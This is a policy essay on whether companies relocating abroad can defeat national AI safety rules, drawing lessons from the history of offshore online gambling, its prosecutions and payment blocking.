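# Jurisdictional arbitrage as a limit on national AI safety regulation: lessons from offshore gambling

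## What jurisdictional arbitrage is and why it might limit AI rules

Jurisdictional arbitrage means placing a company, its staff, its servers or its legal seat in a state with weaker rules in order to escape stricter ones. The stricter rules are those of the market state, where the users are. The host state is where the company operates or is licensed. Online casinos and bookmakers have done this since the 1990s by holding a licence in one country and taking bets from residents of others that forbid or heavily tax the business. Governments have responded with prosecutions, orders to banks, website blocking, licensing schemes and trade litigation, which together provide a long record of what happens when a state tries to regulate a supplier it cannot arrest.

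AI safety rules raise the same problem. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on regulating AI through the companies that rent out computing power, identifies a risk that developers will move to states with lower standards, and leaves open how to give them reasons to stay. The size of this risk matters because a national AI law might do little more than change where the least careful developers work if the risk is large, whereas a small risk would be a poor reason not to legislate.

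### Arbitrage, redesign, concealment and withdrawal

Legal scholars mostly write about a wider category, regulatory arbitrage. *The Law of Two Prices* (Partnoy, 2019) describes it as exploiting the gap between the economic substance of a transaction and its legal treatment. Jurisdictional arbitrage exploits differences in legal treatment between places. Pollman, in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*, gives the example of Facebook, which changed its terms of service so that its American headquarters, instead of its Irish office, handled the data of 1.5 billion users. American privacy law was less strict, and Facebook did not have to change its product.

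Murray (2026), in *The Offshore Origins of Regulatory Arbitrage*, traces the wider term "regulatory arbitrage" to debates about offshore finance in the era of deregulation and finds little agreement on what it covers. Some writers now apply it to all legal avoidance, which Murray thinks encourages the belief that regulation is futile. Companies can respond to a rule in several ways that are not jurisdictional arbitrage.

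A company that redesigns its product to meet a rule is complying, even if reluctantly. Apple did this when it moved its chargers to the USB-C standard after the European Union required it. A company that stops serving the country has left the market, as Google and Meta did in China when they would not accept its censorship laws. Users may lose by that, but the rule has not failed. In concealed evasion, the company breaks the law and depends on nobody finding out, for instance by lying about where its users live. An offshore bookmaker can print its address and licence number on its home page because its offshore location protects it.

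Companies can also operate in a grey zone that Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, call "avoision", which means complying with the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. One of their examples concerns the EU's AI Act, which covers foreign providers when people use a system's output in the Union. A company could run the system elsewhere and give its output to an employee outside the EU, who then makes the decision that affects a European. It is then arguable whether anyone "used" the output in the Union. The Act's drafters anticipated some of this and wrote in its preamble that it should cover output *intended* for use there. Yew and colleagues say that documented cases are still scarce, so their catalogue consists of hypotheses supported by analogies from other fields. One of those analogies instead suggests that such strategies can fail. Google argued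 that an Illinois law on biometric privacy could not cover processing on its remote servers, but the court refused to dismiss the case because Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them through an Illinois internet address.

Jurisdictional arbitrage overlaps with avoision but does not require a loophole. An offshore operator may clearly break the market state's law and still face little risk of punishment.

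### Why laws cross borders more easily than police

International lawyers divide a state's authority into three powers. *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction* (Ryngaert, 2021) takes its definitions of them from an influential American summary of foreign relations law. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the authority to make law for persons, property or conduct. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the authority to apply that law to someone, mainly through courts. Jurisdiction to enforce is the authority to compel compliance, for example by arrest or seizure.

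A state may make laws about conduct abroad if it has a "genuine connection" with that conduct. The usual connections are territory, nationality, national security, and a short list of crimes that concern every state. Online, states rely mostly on territory. In *Jurisdiction in Cyberspace*, a report by European and Chinese lawyers, van Benthem, Kulesza and colleagues (2024) explain that a state can claim jurisdiction over an act that begins abroad but is completed on its own soil. They see states using this basis more often, since companies can choose where they process data and outsiders often cannot tell where that is. Many states go further and claim jurisdiction over conduct that merely has substantial effects at home, a doctrine with its roots in competition law. Van Benthem, Kulesza and colleagues are wary of that step, because on the internet almost anything can be said to affect almost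 anything else.

International law sets only loose limits on how far a state's laws can reach. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state could extend its laws to acts abroad unless some rule forbade it. According to van Benthem and colleagues, states no longer accept that much freedom and expect some link between the state and the act. The court also held that a state may not exercise its power on another's territory without permission, and that rule still stands.

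A state can pass a statute about a foreign bookmaker without sending anyone across a border. Arresting the bookmaker, searching the office or seizing the servers means sending agents into a country where another government has sole authority over the use of force. Adjudication falls somewhere between making law and enforcing it. A court can hear a case against an absent company and order it to pay, but the order is effective only to the extent that the state can collect the money.

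Goldsmith (1998) argues in *Against Cyberanarchy* that Tobago could pass a law binding the whole world but would then have to enforce it. In practice, a state can enforce its law only against people who are present or hold assets on its territory, people it can extradite, and people against whom it can win a judgment that a foreign court will enforce. The last option is limited because countries have no general duty to enforce each other's judgments and often refuse when a judgment conflicts with their own policy.

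Goldsmith was replying to writers who thought the internet ungovernable. *The Internet As A Source Of Regulatory Arbitrage* (Froomkin, 1997) held a milder version of their view. It argued that any country connected to the network would find censorship, data protection and securities law harder to enforce, but that the prediction that income tax would collapse too was "vastly overstated". Goldsmith answered that foreign suppliers depend on local companies, which a state can regulate. Such a company is a chokepoint if the supplier cannot easily replace it and the state can compel it. But he conceded that none of his tools definitively solved the problem of suppliers who relocate to a safe haven.

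### Rules on training, offering and using a model

How much relocation matters for AI depends on what a rule regulates. Some rules govern training, when a developer builds a model. For example, a law might require security measures or tests for dangerous abilities before a large training run. Other rules set conditions for offering a finished model to people in the market state. A third kind governs how a model is used, for instance by an employer to screen job applicants. The law often calls a company like this employer a deployer, meaning one that offers or uses an AI system, commonly built on another company's model.

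Rules on training are weakest against companies that are willing to move. Developers train models wherever they have compute, the processing power supplied mainly by specialised chips in data centres. A state can inspect or stop the training if the chips, the staff or the company are on its territory. *AI companies face trans-Atlantic regulatory 'sandwich'* (Bertuzzi and Miller, 2026) contrasts California, whose laws can shape AI from its inception because most of the leading companies are there, with Europe, whose influence comes from a market too large and profitable to give up. California's influence would weaken if the developers left. Europe's does not depend on where they are, but it comes from control over sales, which is awkward to use to regulate training that has already happened. For example, the AI Act requires providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but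 Yew and colleagues report that it is unsettled whether that law covers training done outside the EU.

Rules on use are the easiest to enforce, at least against hospitals, banks and employers, which have premises and staff in the country. They do little about a user who is also abroad. A bookmaker must get money from residents of the market state to profit from them, but someone who uses an AI model in one country to break into computers in another needs no customers there. Open-weight models also weaken rules on offering. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run the models, and nobody needs to go on supplying them after publication.

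### When moving pays

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe regulation as a sequential game between a government and a company. The government first decides whether to regulate. If it does, the company complies or evades. If the company evades, the government either tolerates the evasion or escalates, for example by extending its law to foreign conduct with local effects. The company may finally withdraw from the market. The game can end with no regulation, with compliance and a locally adapted product, with partial evasion in which non-compliant products stay on sale, or with withdrawal. Compliance is more likely when evasion would cost more and when companies fear later escalation, so a credible threat can partly replace enforcement.

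The full article, *AI regulation* (2025), adds a dilemma for governments and companies alike: they must trade the risk of arbitrage against the risk of fragmentation, in which national regimes drift so far apart that serving several of them becomes expensive. Its model is a stylised one. For a company that is thinking of relocating, the comparison at the evasion step comes down to a simple inequality. The company moves and goes on serving the market if

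*C* > *M* + *B* + *P*

where *C* is the cost of complying, *M* the cost of moving, *B* the revenue it would lose to blocking, and *P* the expected penalties, that is, the chance of having to pay multiplied by the amount. All four cover the same period. If both sides exceed what the market is worth to the company, it leaves.

This example uses invented figures. An online gambling operator earns $100 million a year in revenue from the market state's residents and would keep $60 million of it before any of the costs above. A licence would cost it $25 million a year, made up of $20 million in gambling tax and $5 million for identity checks and the protection of problem gamblers. Moving has a one-time cost of $10 million. Each year there is a 2% chance that the state detains an executive or seizes an asset and extracts $200 million, so the expected penalty is $4 million a year. The state can also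 use payment blocking, which requires banks, card networks and payment firms to refuse transactions with unlawful suppliers. Weak blocking costs the operator 8% of its revenue and strong blocking 25%. The table shows the totals over five years, without discounting, and treats lost revenue as lost profit.

| Illustrative five-year totals, $ million | Licence on offer, weak blocking | Licence on offer, strong blocking | Outright ban, strong blocking |
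|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of complying (*C*) | 125 | 125 | 300 |
| Cost of moving (*M*) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Revenue lost to blocking (*B*) | 40 | 125 | 125 |
| Expected penalties (*P*) | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| *M* + *B* + *P* | 70 | 155 | 155 |
| Cheaper course for the operator | Move | Take the licence | Move |

The blocking that brings the operator into the licensed market would not make it comply with a ban. Complying with a ban means giving up the whole $300 million, so blocking would have to remove more than 54% of revenue to make compliance the cheaper option, compared with 19% when a licence is available. Even while blocking is weak, the state could make the licence the better deal by setting the gambling tax below $9 million a year. Gambling regulators call their aim channelling, which means moving users from unlicensed to licensed suppliers. They measure it by the channelling rate, the licensed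 share of the market.

For AI, the sizes of the terms are much less certain. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that bringing some systems into line with the AI Act could cost as much as €400,000, against fines of up to €35 million or 7% of global revenue. With figures like these, a large company with assets in Europe has little to gain by moving out of reach. Frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest current capability, would have a stronger reason to move if a rule delayed or forbade their next model, because *C* would then include the profits of that model.

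*M* is easy to underestimate. Pollman points out that laws come bundled with capital, skilled workers and other laws that a company likes, which is how California has stayed attractive despite high taxes and costs. Aggressive arbitrage can also provoke a public reaction that hurts the company more than the rule did. Companies can also get the rule changed, an option the inequality omits. The scooter company Bird would have stayed small if it had operated only in cities with favourable laws, so it often enlisted its users and lobbied until officials wrote new rules.

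Gambling operators went mostly to small states, but AI companies may move to a large one. In January 2025 an American executive order rescinded several federal safety and transparency requirements for AI, and Lancieri and colleagues suggest that this may encourage companies to shift operations to the United States. A large host state with its own capital, engineers and data centres would lower *M* considerably.

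### The argument in five premises

The case that arbitrage defeats national AI rules can be set out as follows.

1. The company can move out of the market state's reach.
2. From there it can still serve the market state's residents, or affect them.
3. Intermediaries cannot or will not stop it.
4. The host state will not help.
5. Trade law or trade pressure penalises the market state for acting.

Therefore the rule binds only the willing.

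A company escapes regulation only if the first four premises all hold. If it cannot take its engineers and chips abroad, inspectors can still reach it. If it can move but can no longer reach the residents, it has in effect withdrawn from the market. Banks or cloud companies can enforce the rules at home by cutting it off, and a host state that cooperates can send its own police. The premise about trade means that countermeasures carry trade costs, so a government able to escalate may prefer to tolerate the evasion.

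Writers on AI tend to assert parts of this argument without testing them. UNU's *AI Governance Arbitrage* argues that fragmented governance encourages developers to avoid burdensome safety audits. Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* describes companies exploiting permissive jurisdictions while reaching restrictive ones through intermediaries. The restrictive state could put pressure on those intermediaries, since its courts can reach any that have an office in the country. However, *Governing Through the Cloud* acknowledges that compute providers might relocate too.

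Even if every premise is largely true, "binds only the willing" is probably too strong. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Different Take on the New Internet Gambling Law*, a blog post about a 2006 American statute, considers the law's marginal effect in response to the complaint that gamblers would easily get around it. Many drivers speed, but speed limits still slow traffic. The useful measure is leakage, the share of an activity that continues outside the rule. How much leakage a state can tolerate depends on the harm. If a tenth of gamblers stay with unlicensed sites, the law still protects the rest, but even one user outside a rule meant to keep a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon could be too many.

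### Offshore finance, and why gambling is the better test

*Offshore* (Nussbaum, 2023), an early essay applying this argument to AI, takes money laundering as its model. Nussbaum imagines a firm that wants to sell election disinformation to a party in a neighbouring country. A holding company in Bermuda licenses an algorithm from a firm in Ireland, buys training data from a country with little privacy law, rents a data centre in Brazil, and sends the profits to a shell company in Guernsey. Each part of the operation is located where the law is most convenient, and no single government sees all of it. Nussbaum also draws a comparison with shipping, where owners register vessels in Panama or Liberia to avoid costly safety and labour rules. If this works for ships, which are large and easy to track, Nussbaum reasons, software should be even harder to control.

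The shipping comparison is weaker than it seems, because a ship docked in Rotterdam is within reach of the Dutch authorities whatever flag it flies. Similarly, an AI company that needs customers, chips or bank accounts in a strict state is within reach of that state's authorities. Nussbaum partly concedes this. The remedies Nussbaum expects include deputising large technology companies, much as governments have made banks police money laundering, along with international task forces, whistleblowers and journalists, but Nussbaum adds that all this "may not work very well". Nussbaum also says that in 2023 the most effective models belonged to large firms with much to lose, so the forecast depends on capable models becoming smaller and cheaper and spreading to less careful owners.

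Claims about jurisdictional arbitrage are hard to test in offshore finance, because secrecy is a large part of what the industry sells and researchers have to estimate its size from indirect evidence. Offshore gambling is easier to study because casinos have to let strangers find and pay them, which leaves websites, licences, advertisements and payment records to count. Governments also tried different remedies at different dates, so researchers can compare results before and after a remedy, and between countries. A World Trade Organization tribunal even considered the premise about trade, in a case that Antigua brought against the United States.

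Gambling was an early test case for internet regulation. In July 1998 the US Senate approved an Internet Gambling Prohibition Act, and many commentators said it would not stop or even reduce online betting. In *What Internet Gambling Legislation Teaches About Internet Regulation*, Goldsmith used the bill to examine the widely held view that national governments cannot regulate the internet.

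## How online gambling moved offshore

When the Senate voted in July 1998, most of the sites it wanted to ban were already abroad. Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean state of about 64,000 people, had registered 31 gambling operations, according to testimony to Congress that Laffey (2008) cites in *Risky Business*, a study of the industry's American trade. Few of these companies had relocated. The US Department of Justice took the view that a 1961 statute already outlawed online gambling, so the large American casinos stayed out and newcomers set up offshore from the start. This was easier than relocating an established business, since a new company has no offices to give up and few employees to persuade.

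### What the host states offered

MercoPress (2026) traces the industry to a 1994 Antiguan law, which it credits with the first licences for internet betting. That law, *The Free Trade and Processing Zone Act, 1994* (Parliament of Antigua and Barbuda), was a general scheme for attracting business, and the sections that created the zone and its incentives did not mention gambling. They let a licensed company carry on any business that Antiguan law did not specifically prohibit, and exempted it from taxes on that business, on imported equipment and on profits it sent home. An official who disclosed a company's affairs without permission risked five years in prison.

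Antigua later set terms specifically for gambling. Under a law passed in 1997, the government charged $100,000 a year for an internet casino licence, the Los Angeles Times reported that year in *'Virtual Casinos' Cash In on Lax Rules in Antigua*. A sports betting licence cost $75,000, according to Pontell, Geis and Brown (2007) in *Offshore Internet Gambling and the World Trade Organization*. They attribute the policy to Antigua's need for income after sugar prices collapsed and a hurricane wrecked hotels in 1995. The island also had an undersea cable to the United States, which mattered to bookmakers who took many of their bets by telephone. At the peak in 1999, 119 licensed operators employed about 3,000 people and produced a tenth of the country's gross national product.

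Supervision in Antigua was light. Bill Scott, an American bookmaker who had moved his business from nearby St. Martin, told the Los Angeles Times that he liked Antigua's telephone system and its confidentiality. He said he welcomed the large package of new regulations the government had just sent him but doubted that anyone knew enough to regulate internet casinos.

Laffey reports that Costa Rica demanded even less, letting bookmakers operate without a licence although its own laws prohibited gambling. Other operators took licences from Kahnawake, a Mohawk territory in Canada, or from Curaçao, Malta, Gibraltar or Alderney, one of the Channel Islands. By 2006 Gibraltar and Alderney licensed the most valuable companies in the business. Operating from a place with no rules had a commercial drawback, because some operators had a reputation for fixing games or refusing to pay winners, and many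 people hesitated to send money to a website in the Caribbean.

### What stayed within American reach

A gambling company that went offshore usually moved its licence, its legal seat and the staff who handled the bets. Brunker's *Americans stranded in paradise* describes about 20 Antiguans and a handful of foreigners answering telephones and posting odds for World Sports Exchange above a children's clothing store in Antigua. The company's customers remained in the United States, as did the banks that sent their money and the radio stations and newspapers that carried its advertisements.

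Some offshore operators also kept equipment in the United States. Gambling and the Law's *The Law of Internet Gambling* notes that an operator's computer may be there even if the operator claims to work overseas under a foreign licence. BetonSports, a large bookmaker in Costa Rica, had some of its web servers in Miami and controlled them from Costa Rica, according to Courthouse News's *BetonSports Mogul Gets 4 Years in Prison*. Its toll-free telephone lines also ended in the United States, where the company forwarded the calls abroad.

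The owners were also exposed to American law. Many were American citizens with relatives in the United States, and their executives flew through American airports. The argument's first premise, that a company can move out of the market state's reach, therefore depends on how much the company is prepared to move. American prosecutors tested this premise three times in a little over a decade.

### The trial of Jay Cohen

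In 1996 Jay Cohen left a trading firm in San Francisco and founded World Sports Exchange in Antigua with other Americans. The company took bets on American sports and advertised across the United States. Customers there wired it about $5.3 million in one fifteen-month period, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's ruling on Cohen's appeal, *United States v. Cohen* (2001). FBI agents in New York had also opened accounts and placed bets. In the spring of 1998 prosecutors charged 21 people from nine offshore sites, as Salon (2000) reported, and Cohen was the only partner in his company who returned to the United States to face trial.

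The charge was under the Wire Act of 1961, which forbids betting businesses from using telephone lines or similar facilities to transmit bets on sport across state or national borders. It also forbids them from sending information that helps people place such bets, or messages that entitle someone to money from them. The maximum sentence on each count is two years.

Cohen's defence was that the bets took place in Antigua. New customers first had to send at least $300 to an account on the island. Cohen argued that when they later telephoned or clicked, they were only instructing World Sports Exchange to place a bet in a country where betting was legal, with money that was already there. He said New York's own off-track betting shops ran telephone accounts for horse racing on the same principle.

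The trial judge's instructions made it hard for the jury to accept this argument. The judge told them that if someone in New York signalled a wish to make a particular bet and the company signalled its acceptance, that counted as transmitting a bet, whatever the company called it. The appeal judges agreed. They added that the argument could not have saved Cohen anyway, because sending betting information was also a crime unless betting was legal at both ends, and New York's constitution forbade bookmaking. Cohen argued that a New Yorker who placed a bet committed no crime, but the judges held that "legal" means permitted by law, which requires more than not being criminal. Cohen's belief that he was acting lawfully was no defence, because the prosecution had to show only that he knew he was doing the things the statute describes.

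Cohen received 21 months in prison, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2002 (Zagaris, 2002, *U.S. Supreme Court Declines to Review Conviction of Jay Cohen for Internet Gaming*). The ruling settled that American law could apply to a bet between New York and Antigua, but it gave the government no new means of arresting anyone in Antigua.

Cohen's partners Steve Schillinger and Hayden Ware, whom prosecutors had also charged, stayed on the island and kept the company running. Schillinger said in late 1999 that it handled between $100 million and $200 million in bets a year, and later told Brunker that it had grown steadily since. He also said that he had missed his father's funeral because he feared agents would be waiting at the airport. Laffey found World Sports Exchange still in business nearly a decade after the charges and concludes that Cohen's main mistake was going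 home. That seems right as a description of the legal risk, but staying abroad meant that the two partners could not visit their own country.

The case may have frightened other operators. Pontell and colleagues report that Antigua's licensed operators fell from 119 in 1999 to 29 in 2003, following Cohen's conviction, and that employment fell below 500. But Americans still had places to bet online. Online gambling as a whole grew from less than $1 billion in 1998 to about $13 billion in 2005, with half the revenue coming from the United States.

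### Share sales in London

Offshore companies that wanted to look respectable began selling shares on the London Stock Exchange in 2001. Laffey counts nine gambling companies serving Americans that had listed there by 2006, along with five firms that supplied them with payments, software or other services. The largest, PartyGaming, was worth more than British Airways when it listed in 2005. These companies depended heavily on the United States, where they were at odds with the authorities. The country supplied 71% of PartyGaming's revenue and 95% of BetonSports'. Another bookmaker, SportingBet, warned in its prospectus that its business probably broke American federal law and that individuals could go to prison.

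Laffey's list also gives the licensing authority for every company except three payment and media firms, which the totals below leave out.

| Licensing authority | Listed companies | Value, June 2006 (£ million) | Value, June 2007 (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibraltar | PartyGaming, 888 | 5,341 | 1,654 |
| Alderney | SportingBet, Playtech | 2,376 | 1,083 |
| Antigua | BetonSports, World Gaming, Betcorp | 281 | Delisted |
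| Kahnawake | Excapsa, Fairground | 171 | Delisted |
| Alderney and Curaçao | Cryptologic | 162 | 153 |
| Curaçao | Leisure & Gaming | 80 | 12 |

Between the two dates, American police arrested senior figures from the industry, and Congress passed a law against taking payments for unlawful internet gambling. The law did not extend to Gibraltar, but it ended the argument that online gambling was a legal grey area in America. Companies listed in London could not openly break American law and keep their listings, so they stopped serving Americans, and PartyGaming lost 58% of its value in a day.

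### BetonSports and Neteller

Gary Kaplan, the founder of BetonSports, practised jurisdictional arbitrage in stages. According to the charges set out in the Department of Justice's *Eleven Individuals and Four Corporations Indicted on Racketeering, Conspiracy and Fraud Charges* (2006), he started as a bookmaker in New York City, was arrested there in 1993, moved to Florida, and eventually settled in Costa Rica. He then made more than $100 million by selling BetonSports shares in London in 2004.

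The prosecutors unsealed the charges in July 2006 and first targeted everything that was still in the United States. Police arrested BetonSports's chief executive, David Carruthers, in Fort Worth, Texas. InternetNews reported in *BetonSports Folds U.S. Hand* that he was changing planes there on his way from London to Costa Rica. The prosecutors also charged three companies in Florida, one of which had shipped equipment to BetonSports. The FBI told four telephone companies to cut off BetonSports's lines, and a judge ordered BetonSports to stop taking American bets. It soon left the American market, and could then pay refunds and wages only if banks released its money.

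Kaplan was in Costa Rica when the charges became public. Eight months later, police arrested him in the Dominican Republic on an international warrant and sent him to Puerto Rico, which is American territory. In *Founder of Betonsports Arrested* (2007), the Department of Justice thanked Interpol and the Dominican authorities for their help. Kaplan pleaded guilty, received 51 months in prison and forfeited $43.65 million, even though the proceeds of the share sale had gone into Jersey trusts and Swiss bank accounts. A judge fined BetOnSports itself $28.2 million in 2009, but by then the company owed more than its assets were worth, and lawyers on both sides told the Associated Press that it would probably never pay (*BetOnSports fined $28 million, gets probation*, 2009). Its customers lost between $7 million and $20 million, according to Justice Department figures that Pelofsky and Vicini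 quote in *BetOnSports founder gets 51 months in U.S. prison*.

Neteller, a payment company on the Isle of Man, moved money between gamblers and gambling sites but took no bets itself. Its founders, both Canadians, had already left its board when police arrested them in January 2007, one in the US Virgin Islands and the other in Malibu. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, announced the arrests in *U.S. Charges Two Founders of Payment Services Company with Laundering Billions* (2007).

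Neteller later admitted that it had worked in the United States through agents and companies that it controlled but did not own, to avoid detection and American jurisdiction. Its London prospectus had stated that its conduct violated American law. That July, according to the same office's *Isle of Man-Based Internet Payment Company NETeller PLC Admits Criminal Wrongdoing* (2007), the company agreed to forfeit $136 million, return about $94 million to American customers and accept an outside monitor. Its founders agreed to forfeit another $100 million. Unlike BetonSports, Neteller still had a business to protect, which probably explains why prosecutors could extract so much from a company based abroad.

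Early operators in Antigua also faced US charges. In May 2006 a court in Washington unsealed charges against William Scott and WorldWide Telesports over an estimated $250 million in bets, as the Department of Justice reported in *Money Laundering Indictment Unsealed Against Major Internet Gambling Site Operators* (2006). Scott is apparently the Bill Scott who had praised Antigua's telephones nine years earlier.

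### The companies that took over

American visits to gambling sites fell by 27% in the first month after the new law, according to ComScore, a web-measurement firm cited by Laffey. Many players then moved to sites run by privately held companies. By June 2007, American traffic to three of these, the poker sites PokerStars, Full Tilt Poker and UltimateBet, had risen sharply.

Executives at two sites that still accepted American players told InformationWeek in 2007 that revenue was near or above its mid-2006 level. They spoke anonymously and had an interest in sounding confident, but the traffic figures are consistent with their claims. The threat of arrest did keep some people out of the American market. Jez San, founder of the British site PKR, never let Americans play for money because he wanted to keep visiting the United States without being arrested.

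The private companies believed they were beyond the reach of American law. Absolute Poker, which stayed in the market, announced in October 2006 that Congress "has no control over" its payments, but it depended on American banks, most of which refused to handle gambling money. Prosecutors later alleged that the three largest poker companies had disguised players' deposits as purchases of jewellery and golf balls from online shops that did not exist. When banks discovered this, two of the companies and their payment agents turned to small, struggling banks. The part-owner of one such bank, in Utah, allegedly agreed to process the payments in return for a $10 million investment.

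On 15 April 2011 the prosecutors charged eleven people, including the founders of PokerStars, Full Tilt Poker and Absolute Poker. Eight of them were outside the United States, according to *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Charges Principals of Three Largest Internet Poker Companies* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2011). This time the government could act without waiting for them to travel. A court froze about 76 bank accounts in 14 countries, and the government seized the five .com addresses that players used to reach the companies' games. An American company runs the central register of .com addresses.

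PokerStars and Full Tilt reached agreements with the government in five days. They got their domain names back on condition that they shut out American players and accepted a monitor. The agreements, which the same office described in *United States Enters Domain-Name Use Agreements with Two Online Poker Companies* (2011), expressly let them keep offering poker to everyone else. The United States could have stopped their business everywhere, at least for a time, but it used that power only to remove them from the American market.

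In July 2012, PokerStars agreed to a $731 million settlement, forfeiting $547 million and taking on about $184 million that Full Tilt owed its foreign players. Full Tilt gave up virtually all its assets, which PokerStars acquired under the deal, and Absolute Poker agreed to forfeit all of its own. According to the office's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces $731 Million Settlement Of Money Laundering And Forfeiture* (2012), Full Tilt was in no position to resist because, just before the charges, it owed players about $390 million and had only about $60 million in the bank, after paying its owners more than $400 million.

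Prosecutors took longer to reach the people they had charged. Isai Scheinberg, the founder of PokerStars, lived on the Isle of Man and remained free until Swiss police arrested him in June 2019. He pleaded guilty the following March, the last of the eleven defendants to do so, as the office reported in *PokerStars Founder Pleads Guilty*. The judge fined him $30,000 and gave him no further prison time, according to *PokerStars Founder Avoids More Jail Time After Plea* (Brush, 2020).

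Scheinberg and his son had already sold PokerStars in 2014 for $4.9 billion, according to GGB News's *News & Notes*. The settlement came to about 15% of that price, and it had brought PokerStars its main rival's assets. PartyGaming, which obeyed in 2006, lost nearly three-quarters of its market value in a year. The comparison is imperfect because PokerStars had a large business outside the United States, and nobody knows how much of its value came from the five years in which it kept serving Americans. Still, a competitor looking back in 2014 would have struggled to conclude that obeying was the better choice.

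The prosecutions thus weaken the first premise without refuting it. The government could reach most of the defendants because they wanted more than a living in the host state, whether foreign travel, investors' money or a website address that players already knew. World Sports Exchange, whose remaining partners gave up travelling to America, outlasted its prosecution by years. Each time the government removed the companies with the most to lose, it left their customers to companies that had less to lose.

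### Crypto casinos and the size of the market today

That process has continued since 2011. Tom Bell, a law professor, predicted in InformationWeek's 2007 report that the crackdown would push the industry towards anonymous digital cash. Crypto casinos now come close to this, taking deposits and paying winnings in cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin, which a player can send directly to the casino without a bank or card company. An order like the one that froze 76 accounts in 2011 reaches less money when a casino holds its own funds in cryptocurrency. The anonymity is incomplete, since bitcoin transactions appear on a public ledger and most players first buy their coins from an exchange, which a state can regulate. Cryptocurrency also does not prevent a state from seizing a casino's web address or arresting an owner who flies into its territory.

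How much Americans now bet offshore is uncertain, and the best figures are old. Two forecasts for a federal commission already disagreed in 1998, putting online gambling revenue at $651 million and $919 million. The figure of $13 billion for 2005 comes from the annual report of PartyGaming, which had an interest in promoting its shares, although Global Betting and Gaming Consultants, which works for the industry, arrived at a similar $12 billion for the period before the crackdown. The evidence then got worse, because the companies that left the US market in 2006 were the ones that had to publish accounts.

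The gambling trade press article *Unintended Consequences Linger 15 Years After UIGEA Enactment* (Batt, 2021) reports that illegal offshore sites "continue to thrive" but gives no figure for their size. Its sources include lawyers and lobbyists for the licensed industry, which wants the government to eliminate these competitors and so has a reason to stress how large they are.

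## Blocking payments to offshore operators

When a bookmaker moves to Antigua, its customers' banks remain in the market state, which can order them to block payments. Payment blocking therefore tests the argument's third premise, that intermediaries cannot or will not stop an offshore supplier. The poker companies that American prosecutors charged in 2011 had allegedly gone to great lengths to hide their deposits from banks. This suggests that the banks' refusals were costing them money, though it is harder to establish how much blocking costs an operator.

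### How a bank recognises a gambling payment

When a player in Ohio uses a card to deposit $100 with a casino in Antigua, the payment normally involves five parties: the player, the issuing bank that gave the player the card, a card network such as Visa or Mastercard, the acquiring bank that collects card payments for the casino, and the casino itself.

1. The player enters the card details on the casino's website.
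2. The casino sends a request for $100 to its acquiring bank, which may be in a third country.
3. The acquiring bank passes the request to the card network. The message gives the amount, the merchant's name and country, and a four-digit merchant category code for the type of business. The code for betting and casinos is 7995.
4. The network forwards the request to the issuing bank.
5. The issuing bank approves or declines it, usually within seconds.
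6. If it approves, it pays the acquiring bank through the network, the acquiring bank pays the casino, and the player owes the issuing bank $100.

The United States may have no authority over the casino or its acquiring bank, but the bank that issued the gambler's card is on US territory. That bank can decline every payment request marked 7995, the merchant code for gambling, without knowing anything else about the casino. The same card networks also process subscription payments for foreign AI services.

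Blocking can fail because the issuing bank relies on a code that the acquiring bank assigns when it takes on the merchant, based partly on what the merchant says about its business. If a casino passes itself off as a jeweller, the issuing bank sees a jeweller's code. The card networks penalise acquiring banks for false codes, so miscoding carries some risk, but an issuing bank in Ohio cannot easily check whether a code is accurate.

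The code also does not distinguish lawful from unlawful gambling, so a bank that refuses every payment marked 7995 will refuse bets with companies its own state has licensed. The card networks later introduced separate codes for licensed online casinos, lotteries and racing in the United States. Ordinary bank transfers carry no category code, so a bank can block transfers to gambling operators only if it recognises the recipient's name or account number.

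### What the 2006 Act requires

President George W. Bush signed the Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act on 13 October 2006. It forbids gambling businesses from knowingly accepting card payments, electronic transfers, cheques or similar payments for another person's unlawful internet gambling. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Players commit no offence under the Act. A bet counts as unlawful only if another federal or state law forbids it where the player makes it or where the company receives it, so a bank may need to know the law of the player's state to tell which payments to refuse.

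Offshore companies could ignore this prohibition, as many had ignored the Wire Act. The 2006 Act therefore required the Federal Reserve and the Treasury to write rules for payment firms, which had to obey them. They published the rules in November 2008 with a compliance deadline of 1 December 2009, then extended it to 1 June 2010, more than three and a half years after the Act became law.

The rules cover cards, wire transfers, cheques, money-transmission services and the automated clearing house, the system American banks use for routine transfers such as wages and bills. Firms in these systems must have written policies "reasonably designed" to identify and block unlawful gambling payments. Card systems may use category codes to do this. For wires, cheques and clearing-house transfers, the main duty falls on the bank of the business receiving the money. When opening a business account,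 that bank must consider whether the customer might run an unlawful gambling site and, if so, ask for evidence such as a licence. The rules mostly exempt the player's bank, which usually cannot tell what a transfer or cheque is for.

This arrangement works better against casinos that bank in the United States than against offshore casinos, which can use a foreign bank that has no duty under the American rules to ask for a licence. The agencies also declined to publish a list of unlawful sites, so each payment firm had to judge for itself which sites were unlawful. The Act protects a bank that refuses a payment it reasonably believes is unlawful, and few banks would miss the revenue from small bets. The safe course for most banks is therefore to refuse all payments marked as gambling, including lawful ones.

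### E-wallets, processors and cryptocurrency

Several large American card issuers were already refusing gambling payments by 2002, and operators looked for ways to put another company between the bank and the casino. One was the e-wallet, an account that a player tops up from a bank or card and then uses to pay other companies. The player's bank sees a payment to the wallet company and has no record of where the money goes next. Neteller handled gambling payments this way on a large scale until American police arrested its founders in 2007.

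A third-party processor collects payments for many merchants, often under its own name. It should pass on the right category code for each merchant, but a dishonest processor can submit a casino's deposits as sales by another business, as the poker companies' agents allegedly did with invented online shops. If a gambler deposits cryptocurrency, the bank sees only a lawful purchase of coins from an exchange.

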